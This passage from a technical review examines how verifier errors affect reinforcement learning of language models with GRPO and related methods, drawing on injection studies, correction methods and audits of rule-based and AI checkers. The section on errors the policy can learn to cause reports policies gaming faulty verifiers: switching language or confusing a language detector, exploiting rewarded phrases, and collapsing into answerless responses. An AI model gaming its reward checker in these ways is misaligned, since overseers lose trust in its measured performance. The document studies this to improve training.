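| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
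| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change every time, but the speeds fit the theory less well. The theory makes speed proportional to J, yet with a J of −0.1 the model lost nearly all of its ability in the time it took to gain 5.8 points with a J of 0.7. The paper suggests that as the policy got worse, it may have written more responses that ran past the length limit. The software gave those a reward of zero, which would have pushed the real J even lower.

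Of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one whose only errors were rejecting correct programs did better than the one whose only errors were accepting wrong ones. The paper connects this to its results on late training, but those results favour a verifier with no false negatives, which did worse here. The start of training explains the difference better. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ̃ is 1.56 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the other, so the model should learn more than twice as fast with the first. By the same formula, though, training with the J = 0.7 verifier should start no faster than with the first, yet it gained nearly twice as much. The formula assumes very large groups. In groups of 8, a verifier that rejects 70% of the few correct programs leaves about three quarters of groups with no accepted response, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

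*Rate or Fate?* estimates that when the policy is right about half the time, training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. The gap grows later in training. If both error rates are 25%, the paper's late-training formulas imply that getting the share of wrong answers down to 1% takes about 4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and getting it down to 0.1% takes about 14 times as long. A run with a noisy verifier can therefore be far behind when the compute budget runs out, even if in theory it would eventually reach the same accuracy.

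None of the experiments ran long enough to show whether noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones, and *Rate or Fate?* leaves that question open. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers for 500 steps, and included random flips as a comparison. With clean marks, OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% on new sums. It reached 80.0% when the verifier rejected half of the correct answers at random, and 87.4% when the verifier accepted half of the wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the three figures were 85.6%, 84.1% and 82.2%. Egashira and colleagues describe all of these as delays. That fits the Qwen results, but OLMo3-7B's gap of 13.5 points at the end of training is weak evidence that it would eventually catch up. All four noisy runs had a J of 0.5, but the more harmful type of error differed between the two models.

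### Flipping whole groups and flipping single responses

Random flips can also be applied to every mark in a group of responses together, or to each response separately. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained models both ways, using groups of 16 responses, on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and both error rates were 10% in either case.

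Flipping whole groups barely affected Qwen3 8B's final score, which was 0.883, against 0.884 with clean marks. Flipping single responses lowered it to 0.863. A second model, GLM4 9B, scored 0.895 with whole-group flips, 0.835 with single flips and 0.884 with clean marks. The runs with single flips had only one or two random seeds, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is a good algebraic reason to expect one.

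Flipping every mark in a group exactly reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. This factor equals J, because both error rates are p. When p is 10%, 90% of groups have no errors. If each of the 16 marks in a group is flipped separately at the same rate, only 0.9^16, or 19%, of groups have no errors.

The difference between flipping a whole group's rewards and flipping rewards individually is greatest when the policy is already good. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct, so the group should contribute nothing. Flipping the whole group turns sixteen 1s into sixteen 0s, and the group still contributes nothing. If only one reward flips, GRPO gives that correct response an advantage of about −3.9. When each reward has a 10% chance of flipping, at least one flips in about four out of five all-correct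 groups.

With whole-group flips, Plesner and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean score at flip rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, averaged over two late evaluations. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The best score during training fell from 0.900 to 0.817 at a 40% flip rate and to 0.599 at 50%. The score at 50% was still above the untrained model's 0.487, probably because the noise did not affect the penalty for responses with no code block, so the policy could still learn the format.

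A clean set with one response per question would give the same two rates for both kinds of noise, so a developer would need several labelled responses to the same question to tell them apart. The two rates also don't determine how often a group's signal disappears. In another version, Plesner and colleagues made two independent decisions per group: whether to reject every response that deserved acceptance, and whether to accept every response that deserved rejection. With both rates at 20%, this leaves 64% of groups intact, reverses 4% and removes the contrast in 32%, whereas a single decision leaves 80% intact and reverses 20%. The average signal is the same, but its variance is half as large with two decisions.

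### Wrong answer keys

Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a question came up, so a question that pushed the policy in the wrong direction on one pass would usually push it in the right direction on the next. By contrast, an error in an answer key recurs on every pass.

Zhu and Kang studied injected errors with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the model's own wrong answers as answer keys. They took these from an earlier dataset, whose creators had reported that training on entirely wrong keys came within 5% of clean training on the benchmark MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some questions had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to match equivalent expressions. They removed 16.4% of the data using GPT-5 models, a symbolic checker and manual inspection. They then checked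 another 100 keys by hand and found no right ones, which puts the remaining share of right keys below about 3%.

The model trained on the cleaned set of wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting its final answer in a box. The damage grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

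The source of the wrong keys matters because they are answers the policy already tends to give. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones, so training had many mistakes to reinforce. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as keys. A policy rarely matches these whether its answer is right or wrong, so J is close to zero and *Rate or Fate?* would predict almost no change in accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. One plausible cause is that GRPO gives an accidental match the largest possible advantage when it is the only match in its group.

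When half the keys were wrong, Dr. GRPO and three other modified algorithms helped no more than the forward correction did. All of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind clean training. This is consistent with *Rate or Fate?*, because its equation applies to one question at a time and J is negative for a question with a wrong key.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

In the experiments so far, the policy could not change the verifier's error rates by changing how it wrote. Egashira and colleagues allowed this by adding a rule that made the verifier wrong whenever a response had a certain property. They used the same decimal sums, for which an exact checker could measure the true accuracy and both error rates throughout training.

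When the rule rejected correct answers, it did little harm. If the verifier rejected a common way of formatting the answer, the policies learned to use another and lost at most half a point. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English. The false negative rate started close to 1 and J close to 0, but both models still learned. One switched to Chinese, and the other found a way to confuse the language detector. Since the few accepted responses were all correct, the policies could learn to avoid the false rejections while still being rewarded only for correct answers.

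Rules that accepted wrong answers did far more harm. One rule accepted any answer within a certain percentage of the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so the verifier then accepted almost everything and training stalled. With a tolerance of 10%, OLMo3-7B finished at 54.3% instead of 93.5%. Another rule accepted any response containing a chosen word. OLMo3-7B finished at 54.3% with one word and at 2.0% with another.

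To find out why, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 ordinary three-word phrases. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it, and what they call its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage under the true reward of the responses that contain it. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are more accurate than others to the same question. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

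| Share of responses with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases were about equally common, so the two verifiers began with similar false positive rates and a J of nearly 0.9. Yet one policy ended up mediocre and the other useless, because each adopted the whole style of response that went with its phrase. For the second phrase, that style was to repeat the instructions without ever giving an answer. The fourth phrase did almost no harm. It was rarer and went with worse answers, so the policy stopped using it before learning that the verifier rewarded it.

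A verifier with a lower error rate can even lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced a worse final result, apparently because the policy learned to aim too high or too low.

Before training, a clean set would have given the developer accurate error rates and a reassuring J, but no warning of the collapse. Conditional advantage is more useful, and trusted labels on whole groups are enough to measure it. But the developer must already suspect the right phrase, which the experimenters knew because they chose it.

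Trusted labels during training did help. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the exact one on every tenth step, the runs that had stalled came close to the clean result. The runs that had collapsed needed the exact verifier on every second step. At 256 responses a step, these schedules require 12,800 and 64,000 trusted labels respectively, far more than the few hundred needed to estimate two error rates.

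Errors were much less harmful when the verifier made them only some of the time. When it always accepted responses containing the most harmful word, training collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. The main findings also held for Dr. GRPO, for a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds. The outcome also depends on the policy, since one instruction-tuned model never used the harmful word and was not harmed by the same faulty verifier.

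### Certifying updates instead of correcting rewards

If two rates cannot describe the errors, a developer could use clean labels to decide which updates to trust. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a rule that uses the verifier's signals to determine whether to apply each proposed update, check it with a second verifier, or skip it. The method also has a certificate, which is a statistical guarantee that no more than a chosen share of the applied updates push in the wrong direction. The certificate requires clean labels, but the rule does not take them as input.

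The guarantee comes from a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows for a limited budget of second opinions. Let T be the highest acceptable share of harmful updates, h the share that the rule actually lets through, c the share of proposed updates that it applies, K the number of candidate rules and η the tolerable chance of a false guarantee. Rearranging the formula of Hu and colleagues shows that a certificate needs about

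n ≥ log(3K/η) / [2c²(T − h)²]

labels. Take their target of T = 0.08, with one candidate rule and 95% confidence. Even a rule that applies every update and never makes a mistake needs 320 labels. With fewer, the certificate cannot be issued whatever the data look like, and the method then skips every update. If the rule applies 41% of updates, still without a mistake, the number rises to about 1,900.

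Real rules make mistakes, which increase the number of labels needed to certify them. With Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K, Hu and colleagues report that their method applied 41.25% of updates, of which 6.97% were harmful. Certifying a rule with exactly those rates would take about 113,000 labels, because 6.97% is so close to the 8% limit. The normal approximation suggests that about 4,000 labels would be enough to distinguish 6.97% from 8%, so most of the 113,000 are needed only because the guarantee must hold for any distribution. Collecting that many labels is feasible with an answer key but unrealistic with human annotators.

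Applying the same number of updates at random would have let through 2.6 percentage points more harmful ones than the selection did (95% interval 1.6 to 3.6). The certificate also held in 57 of 60 runs with three kinds of noise, including errors that depended on the verifier's confidence and errors that two verifiers shared. But a certificate covers only the policy and verifier that produced its data, so the method requires fresh labels when either changes. Because the policy changes at every training step, a developer would in practice have to choose how often to collect labels for a new certificate.

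### From injected errors to real ones

An injection experiment changes only the marks, so it can attribute a loss of accuracy to a particular error at a particular rate more clearly than any study of a verifier's naturally occurring errors. But the experimenter chooses which error to inject, and the results above range from almost no loss to total collapse depending on that choice.

Two of these studies also tested errors that nobody had designed. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.869, close to the clean 0.884. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it finished at 0.652, and its score fell while the judge's marks kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing tests, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it predicted a pass. However, there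 was only one run with each judge, and each judged a different policy's responses. The decline looks more like the effect of Egashira and colleagues' exploitable errors than that of a 10% random flip.

Zhu and Kang's example was BIRD, a collection of questions about databases with reference queries written by people. They checked 600 training examples and had to correct 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently help here either, and models trained with it were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected examples. Like the injected wrong keys, these errors were tied to particular questions, so random flips would have represented them poorly. A developer needs labelled responses from the verifier in question to tell which kind of error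 it makes.

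## Training runs with real reward models and checkers

An experimenter who injects errors already knows their rates and doesn't need a clean set to estimate them. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the full procedure on three publicly available reward models, estimating each model's error rates before training on its rewards.

### Estimated rates for three reward models

For mathematics, the clean set was the 20% of GSM8K described earlier. For programming, the team used APPS, a collection of competition problems, and inserted bugs into half of the programs. A score above zero counted as an acceptance. Each reward model had a single pair of error rates for all questions. With the rates given earlier, J is 0.588 for AceMath-7B-RM and 0.460 for RLHFlow's 8B model in mathematics, and 0.237 for RM-Mistral-7B in programming.

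The policies then trained for ten passes over the remaining problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems they solved. The two GRPO rows use the variance estimator √Z.

| Method | Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow | 72.61 | 74.88 | 2.27 |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 70.90 | 73.20 | 2.30 |
| Dr. GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow | 63.98 | 68.50 | 4.52 |
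| Dr. GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 52.52 | 59.21 | 6.69 |
| GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow | 76.47 | 79.12 | 2.65 |
| GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 72.37 | 75.18 | 2.81 |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral | 9.01 | 10.50 | 1.49 |
| Dr. GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral | 8.55 | 8.68 | 0.13 |

The corrected run did better in all eight comparisons, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the correction had no effect. The individual gains are less convincing; the smallest is five programs out of 3,765.

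The GRPO experiments give a rough idea of how much runs vary, because standardisation should make corrected and uncorrected runs equivalent. The corrected run scored 3.65 points lower with the RLHFlow model, as already mentioned, 0.76 points higher with AceMath and 0.29 points lower with random flips. Three pairs are a very small sample, but they suggest that equivalent runs typically differ by about 2 points. Four of the six mathematics gains are between 2.3 and 2.8 points, so none of those four would mean much on its own. The two Llama gains are larger, but nobody ran equivalent pairs for that model.

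El Mansouri and colleagues used one random seed, one learning rate and one size of clean set. Repeating the runs with other seeds would show how much of each gain is due to chance. Comparing against a tuned baseline matters even more, because under Dr. GRPO the correction only rescales the rewards, here by 2.17 for RLHFlow and 1.70 for AceMath. Their optimizer, a version of Adam, should cancel most of this rescaling, so the theory doesn't obviously explain a gain of 6.7 points.

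One possible source is a cap on the overall size of each gradient, which the team kept while leaving out the usual clipping of probability ratios. Multiplying the rewards makes more batches reach the cap, which stops any single batch from dominating. If that is the reason, made-up error rates would have worked about as well as estimated ones. A run with deliberately wrong rates would have tested this, but the study doesn't include one.

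### Did the clean set measure the right rates?

Other results suggest that the estimated rates don't describe what happened in training. All three uncorrected runs did worse with AceMath than with the RLHFlow model, by 1.7 to 11.5 points, even though AceMath has a higher J and policies should have learned faster from it. The RLHFlow model also did less harm than expected from its rates. Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% with the RLHFlow model, but only 53.0% with random flips at almost the same rates (0.2 and 0.3). For Qwen3-0.6B, the scores were 72.6% and 65.9%.

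A likely reason is that none of the solutions in the clean set came from the policy. The wrong ones are reference solutions with altered numbers, which often create visible contradictions such as 3 × 4 = 15. A policy's wrong solution may instead misinterpret the question but contain no arithmetic errors. If contradictions are easier to detect than misinterpretations, the estimate of ρ⁺ is too low. The estimate of ρ⁻ could be wrong in either direction, because a reward model may score a short reference solution quite differently from a language model's longer one.

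The team could have avoided this by sampling the policy's own responses to the set-aside problems and labelling them automatically with GSM8K's answer key. This would have taken some computing time but no human work.

The number of labels is also in doubt. The published rates for the RLHFlow model are 0.2157 and 0.3235, and no whole number of errors out of 747 gives either rate. But all four mathematics rates match whole numbers of errors out of 102, namely 22, 33, 2 and 40. If the clean set had only 102 solutions of each kind, the margin on J for the RLHFlow model would be ±0.12 instead of ±0.045.

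Accuracy measured before training poorly predicts the results of training in other cases too. Gupta and Joshi cite the benchmark study *VerifyBench* (2026), in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an evenly split test set, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. Both of the mathematics reward models above have a lower J, yet training Qwen3-0.6B on their uncorrected rewards with Dr. GRPO brought it within 4 points of the result from training on clean marks.

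### Rechecking rejections during training

Rates measured before training can become out of date, and labels on edited solutions may never have been representative. The appeals mechanism of Cai and colleagues avoids both problems because it estimates the false negative rate from the policy's current responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, a small language model rechecks about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections, and the forward correction uses the resulting estimate. With real verifiers, this improved scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule-based reward. When false negatives that depended on the answer's format were injected, the corrected run scored 31.2 and the uncorrected run scored 20.4.

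The labels in this method come from a model that makes mistakes of its own. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues measured a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives for a rule-based checker. An LLM verifier on the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Suppose a model that inaccurate did the rechecking, and the policy is right half the time. Out of every 1,000 responses:

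- The rule-based checker accepts 448 and rejects 552, of which 52 are correct.
- If the model rechecked all 552, it would approve about 44 of the 52 correct responses and 168 of the 500 wrong ones.
- The estimate of ρ⁻ would be 212/(212 + 448), or 32%, about three times the true rate.

Rechecking a random 10% of rejected responses gives the same estimate, on average, as rechecking all of them. A small set of trusted labels could correct that estimate. If the labels show that the rechecking model has a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects its approval share from 38.3% to the true 9.4%. The labels have to come from rejected responses because the rechecking model judges only those, and they may be harder to judge than average.

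The gains do not show that the estimate was accurate, because a wrong ρ̂⁻ need not change the expected direction of the forward-corrected update. The false negative rate was also low, at 10.4%. At that rate J is 0.896, and the backward correction would enlarge the rewards by only 12%. A gain of 1 to 3 points therefore probably depends on how the correction changes the balance between accepted and rejected responses, or between questions.

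A developer who already has a rechecking model could use its verdicts directly. In *TinyV* (2025), a small model rechecks the responses that the rules reject, and the policy gets the reward if the model approves. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step. Unlike an estimated error rate, rechecking can fix systematic errors, such as a rule that always rejects 12/36.

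Repair requires a much better rechecking model than estimation does. With the inaccurate LLM verifier above, repair would cut the false negative rate from 10.4% to about 1.7% but raise the false positive rate from 0 to 33.6%, so J would fall from 0.896 to 0.647. For the same rule-based checker, repair improves J only if the model approves fewer than about 9% of the wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* doesn't report this rate. A developer should measure it first, with a clean set, before using such a model.

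Neither method checks for wrong answers among the responses the rules accept. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training is not, in general, enough to detect such errors. They use audits, which provide trusted labels for some responses, to add a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely. The correction works only if it outweighs the verifier's pressure towards the errors. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing some of the responses reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy.

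### Buying answers for selected questions

El Mansouri and colleagues used about 1,500 known answers to estimate two numbers. Training directly on those questions, with exact rewards, would have been a useful baseline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted labels this way in a setting with no answer key. The policy answers each question eight times, and the most common answer serves as the key. In the version called Reinforcement Learning with Active Verifiable Rewards (RLAVR), the developer can obtain the true answer for a limited share of questions, chosen during training.

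When the most common answer is wrong, it has the same effect as a wrong answer key, so a global pair of error rates would not help. One purchased answer corrects the marks of all eight responses.

The value of a clean label depends on how much it would change the advantages. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure this as the Euclidean distance between the eight advantages computed with the true answer and the eight computed with the majority answer. If four responses share a wrong answer, two are correct and two are wrong in other ways, the distance is 5.0, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight is correct, the true advantages are all zero and the distance is 2.8. If the majority is right, the distance is zero. The best questions to label are therefore those where the policy sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives the same wrong one.

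Calculating this distance requires the correct answer, so the team's method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict the distance from features such as response length and how the answers are split. CARE keeps the majority answer for the 10% to 25% of questions where it seems most reliable, obtains correct answers for another 20%, and discards the rest. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

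| Model | Majority answers only | 20% bought at random | 20% bought by CARE | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.18 | 22.86 | 25.67 | 26.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.03 | 32.15 | 37.07 | 41.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.52 | 35.46 | 43.59 | 44.59 |

On the smallest model, CARE with 40% of the true answers matched training on all of them. But the comparison with random selection overstates CARE's advantage, because the random runs kept the majority answer for every question whose true answer they didn't obtain. Even selecting by the exact distance gave only 39.51 on the largest model when the majority answers for the remaining questions were kept. Dropping those answers improved all the competing methods, so much of CARE's advantage probably comes from discarding doubtful questions.

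Labels collected this way are a poor basis for estimating error rates. CARE selects questions that the verifier has probably judged wrongly, so errors would be far more common in the labeled sample than in training overall. A developer who also wants to estimate error rates would need to reserve some labels for randomly chosen questions.

### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers make nearly all their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes two or three tests may still have bugs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) propose training only on the rejections, without estimating either error rate.

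They first used full test suites or answer keys to measure how reliable each kind of verdict was. The verifiers were a few public tests for programs, a check of format and basic constraints for logic puzzles, and the language model judging its own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The table gives their figures for Qwen3-4B before training, and J calculated from those figures.

| Benchmark | Rejections that were wrong answers | Acceptances that were wrong answers | ρ⁺ | J |
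|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 8.7% | 0.91 |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 10.8% | 0.89 |
| TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 12.1% | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 65.2% | 0.35 |
| OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 87.5% | 0.12 |

The TACO and CodeContests tests have similar false positive rates, but a solution that passes the TACO tests is far more likely to be wrong. The difference comes from the base rate, since the model solves about 6% of TACO problems in a single attempt, compared with 25% of CodeContests problems.

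Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) ignores accepted responses except to count them. If the verifier accepts k of G responses, each rejected response gets the weight

−(k/G) × 2 / (1 + (p₀/p)^0.1)

where p is the response's current probability and p₀ its probability before training. The second factor starts at 1 and falls to one half once the response is about 59,000 times less likely, which is a small change per word in a long response. If the verifier rejects the whole group, the weight is zero.

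Dr. GRPO also gives a rejected response an advantage of −k/G, so NOPO starts out as Dr. GRPO without the updates for accepted responses. Leaving out those updates protects less against false positives than it appears to, because probabilities must sum to one and pushing down the rejected responses therefore raises the accepted ones, including those that are wrong. In large groups, NOPO's expected first update for a question equals Dr. GRPO's multiplied by the share of responses accepted. The two methods differ in the noise of their updates, in how much weight each question gets, and later in how the pressure on rejected responses fades.

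Xu and colleagues mainly report pass@16, the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. With a single attempt on CodeContests, though, GRPO reached 37.2% and NOPO only 26.9%, barely above the untrained model's 25.0%. With 512 attempts, GRPO reached 48.5% and NOPO 67.0%. GRPO concentrates on the accepted responses it happens to sample, while NOPO keeps more variety, which is useful only if something can later pick out the right answer.

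In the main results, the policies were trained and tested on the same problems, although training used only the partial checks. The gain carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks was 29.5% for NOPO, 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model. NOPO helped least where the verifier caught few errors. On OlympiadBench, it scored 0.9 points above GRPO with Qwen3-4B and 0.5 points below it with Qwen3-8B.

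Xu and colleagues argue that rates estimated before training go out of date as a policy learns to pass partial checks. On CodeContests, GRPO raised the false positive rate, while NOPO lowered it from 8.7% to 7.6%. The reliability of rejections can also change. It is 100% by definition for public tests, but for the OlympiadBench critic it depends on the share of the policy's solutions that are correct. The published figures imply that this critic rejects about 0.5% of correct solutions and 12.5% of wrong ones. If the policy's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while those rates stayed the same, the share of rejected solutions that were actually wrong would fall from 96% to 72%. A developer using NOPO with an AI judge would therefore still need trusted labels on a sample of rejected responses, and new ones as the policy improves.

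## Audits of real verifiers: are error rates constant, independent and stable?

A correction with two fixed rates assumes that the verifier errs about equally often on every kind of question, that each label adds new information, and that the rates stay the same while the policy learns. Several studies that measured verifiers without correcting any training provide evidence on these assumptions. Most used fixed collections of responses, so they show how a verifier's error rates vary but not how a policy would respond to the errors.

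### Error rates by answer format

*Where the Verifier Fails* applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two are configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX (a notation for typing formulas) and one that looks for plain expressions. The third tidies up both answers as strings and compares them. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

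The table covers the rewrites that are certain to be equivalent to the reference, so a perfect checker would accept 100%. The audit's main figures count only the formats that each checker is supposed to handle. The last column, calculated from the published counts, includes all 31,266 equivalent rewrites.

| Checker | Accepted, formats it claims to handle | Accepted, all formats |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |
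| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Symbolic cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| String comparison | 95.2% | 87% |

The string comparison rejects all sets and unreduced fractions, but the audit did not count these against it, which is partly why it leads in the first column. The cascade accepted every equivalent answer it processed, but it crashed or timed out on the other 12.7%. The counts imply that the string comparison rejects nearly all the answers on which the cascade fails, so the two checkers would give nearly identical rewards on these answers if the training software gives a crash a reward of 0.

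Within a single checker, the false negative rate depends heavily on the format:

| Kind of rewrite | Math-Verify, LaTeX | String comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | 37.2% | 4.4% |
| Sets | 37.5% | 100% |
| Square roots | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Unreduced fractions | 0.0% | 100% |

Sampling error cannot explain these differences, since even the smallest category has 404 rewrites. A policy that writes 12/36 for 1/3 would lose every reward under the string comparison and none under Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration.

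An overall error rate therefore depends on the mix of answer formats. Half of the audit's equivalent rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, for example by adding a full stop. These rewrites caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's errors, and its overall false negative rate was 20.1%. If only 5% of a policy's correct answers had changes of this kind, the rate would be about 4.5%. Leaving 2,000 synthetic reference answers out of the audit also lowers the string comparison's acceptance rate from 95.2% to 87.8% and narrows the gap between the best and worst checkers from 41 points to 31. For formatting errors like these, a developer would do better to remove the full stop before checking than to estimate how often it causes a rejection.

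False positives can be just as uneven. The audit also tested wrong answers that differ from the reference by one. Three checkers rejected all of them. The cascade tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every such answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one otherwise. Its false positive rate on these answers was 16.0% overall, but either 0 or 100% on any given question. A clean set of school arithmetic problems with answers below 10,000 would have given an estimate of zero.

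Rewritten answers exaggerate some of these problems, because a policy doesn't use all formats equally often. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. But *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, by the same author, ran four other rule-based checkers on about 200,000 responses written by Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the checkers agreed on almost all of them. The strictest accepted 24.7% of the responses and the most lenient 26.3%. Switching between any two checkers changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. This is reassuring for small models that, like this one, usually put short answers in a box.

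Rule-based checkers reject more correct answers in some other subjects and question sets. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such checkers on language models' answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the trusted labels, which agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The checkers rejected 14% of correct responses on average, but 22% on one of the more difficult datasets. On general science questions, Math-Verify rejected 53%. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports an even higher rejection rate. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%, and lists and free text caused the most trouble. Some of Gemini's judgments were presumably wrong, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A false negative rate measured on mathematics is therefore of little use for a training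 run that also includes physics.

### Error rates by difficulty

AI judges have trouble with difficult questions for another reason. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary-language reasoning, and judge one another's answers. The judges saw the question and the response but no reference answer. The researchers defined a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, then split the questions by difficulty into four equal groups.

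Judges rejected more correct responses as the questions got harder, in all three subjects. Gupta and Joshi give the figures for the two extremes as 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. These come from a chart of GPT-4o's verdicts in Zhou and colleagues' paper, based on 5,000 correct responses from each group. (Gupta and Joshi's wording suggests that the same verifier also produced the fall in error detection described below, but that was a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B.)

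The main cause seems to be that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If the judge gets the problem wrong, it rejects a correct response. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false negatives on hard problems. GPT-4o dates from 2024. A current judge would probably solve more of these problems, but developers also train current policies on harder ones.

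With rates this far apart, the pooled false negative rate says more about the questions than about the judge. Suppose that all questions are either hard, with a rate of 49.0%, or easy, with a rate of 0.6%:

| Share of correct responses that are to hard questions | Pooled ρ⁻ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 49.0% + 0.90 × 0.6% = 5.4% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 49.0% + 0.50 × 0.6% = 24.8% |

A policy that learns to solve the hard questions will move from the first row towards the second, even though the judge stays the same. A clean set collected at the start of training would give an estimate of 5.4% for ρ⁻, which would not account for most of the later false negatives.

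The pooled rate also does not show how much the policy learns from each question. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between difficulty and how well ordinary judges detect wrong responses. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong responses at every level of difficulty, J is 0.69 on the easy questions and 0.21 on the hard ones. Dr. GRPO then receives less than a third as much signal from the hard questions as from the easy ones, and a global correction does not change that ratio.

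J can be negative for a group of questions. On hard reasoning problems with few answer options, the judges did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues explain how this can happen with three options. A judge that settles on a wrong option rejects every correct response and accepts every wrong response that chose the same option. If the two wrong options are equally popular, it accepts half of the wrong responses, so ρ⁻ = 1, ρ⁺ = 0.5 and J = −0.5. As with a wrong answer key, a positive overall J would hide the problem.

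A developer can look for this pattern by estimating the error rates separately by difficulty, and sorting the questions requires no extra labels. Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis, measuring difficulty by how much eight answers from a small model disagreed, and found the same trend in false negatives. GRPO already samples a group of answers to every question, so disagreement among the policy's own answers could also be used to measure difficulty.

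### Shared errors within a group

Labelling whole GRPO groups is convenient because the training software has already collected the responses. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* tested how much information such labels contain, using 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics questions. It estimated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in errors that lies between groups rather than within them, at 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). The correlation would be 0 if two responses to the same question were no more likely to share an error than two responses to different questions, and 1 if the checker were either right about all the responses in a group or wrong about all of them.

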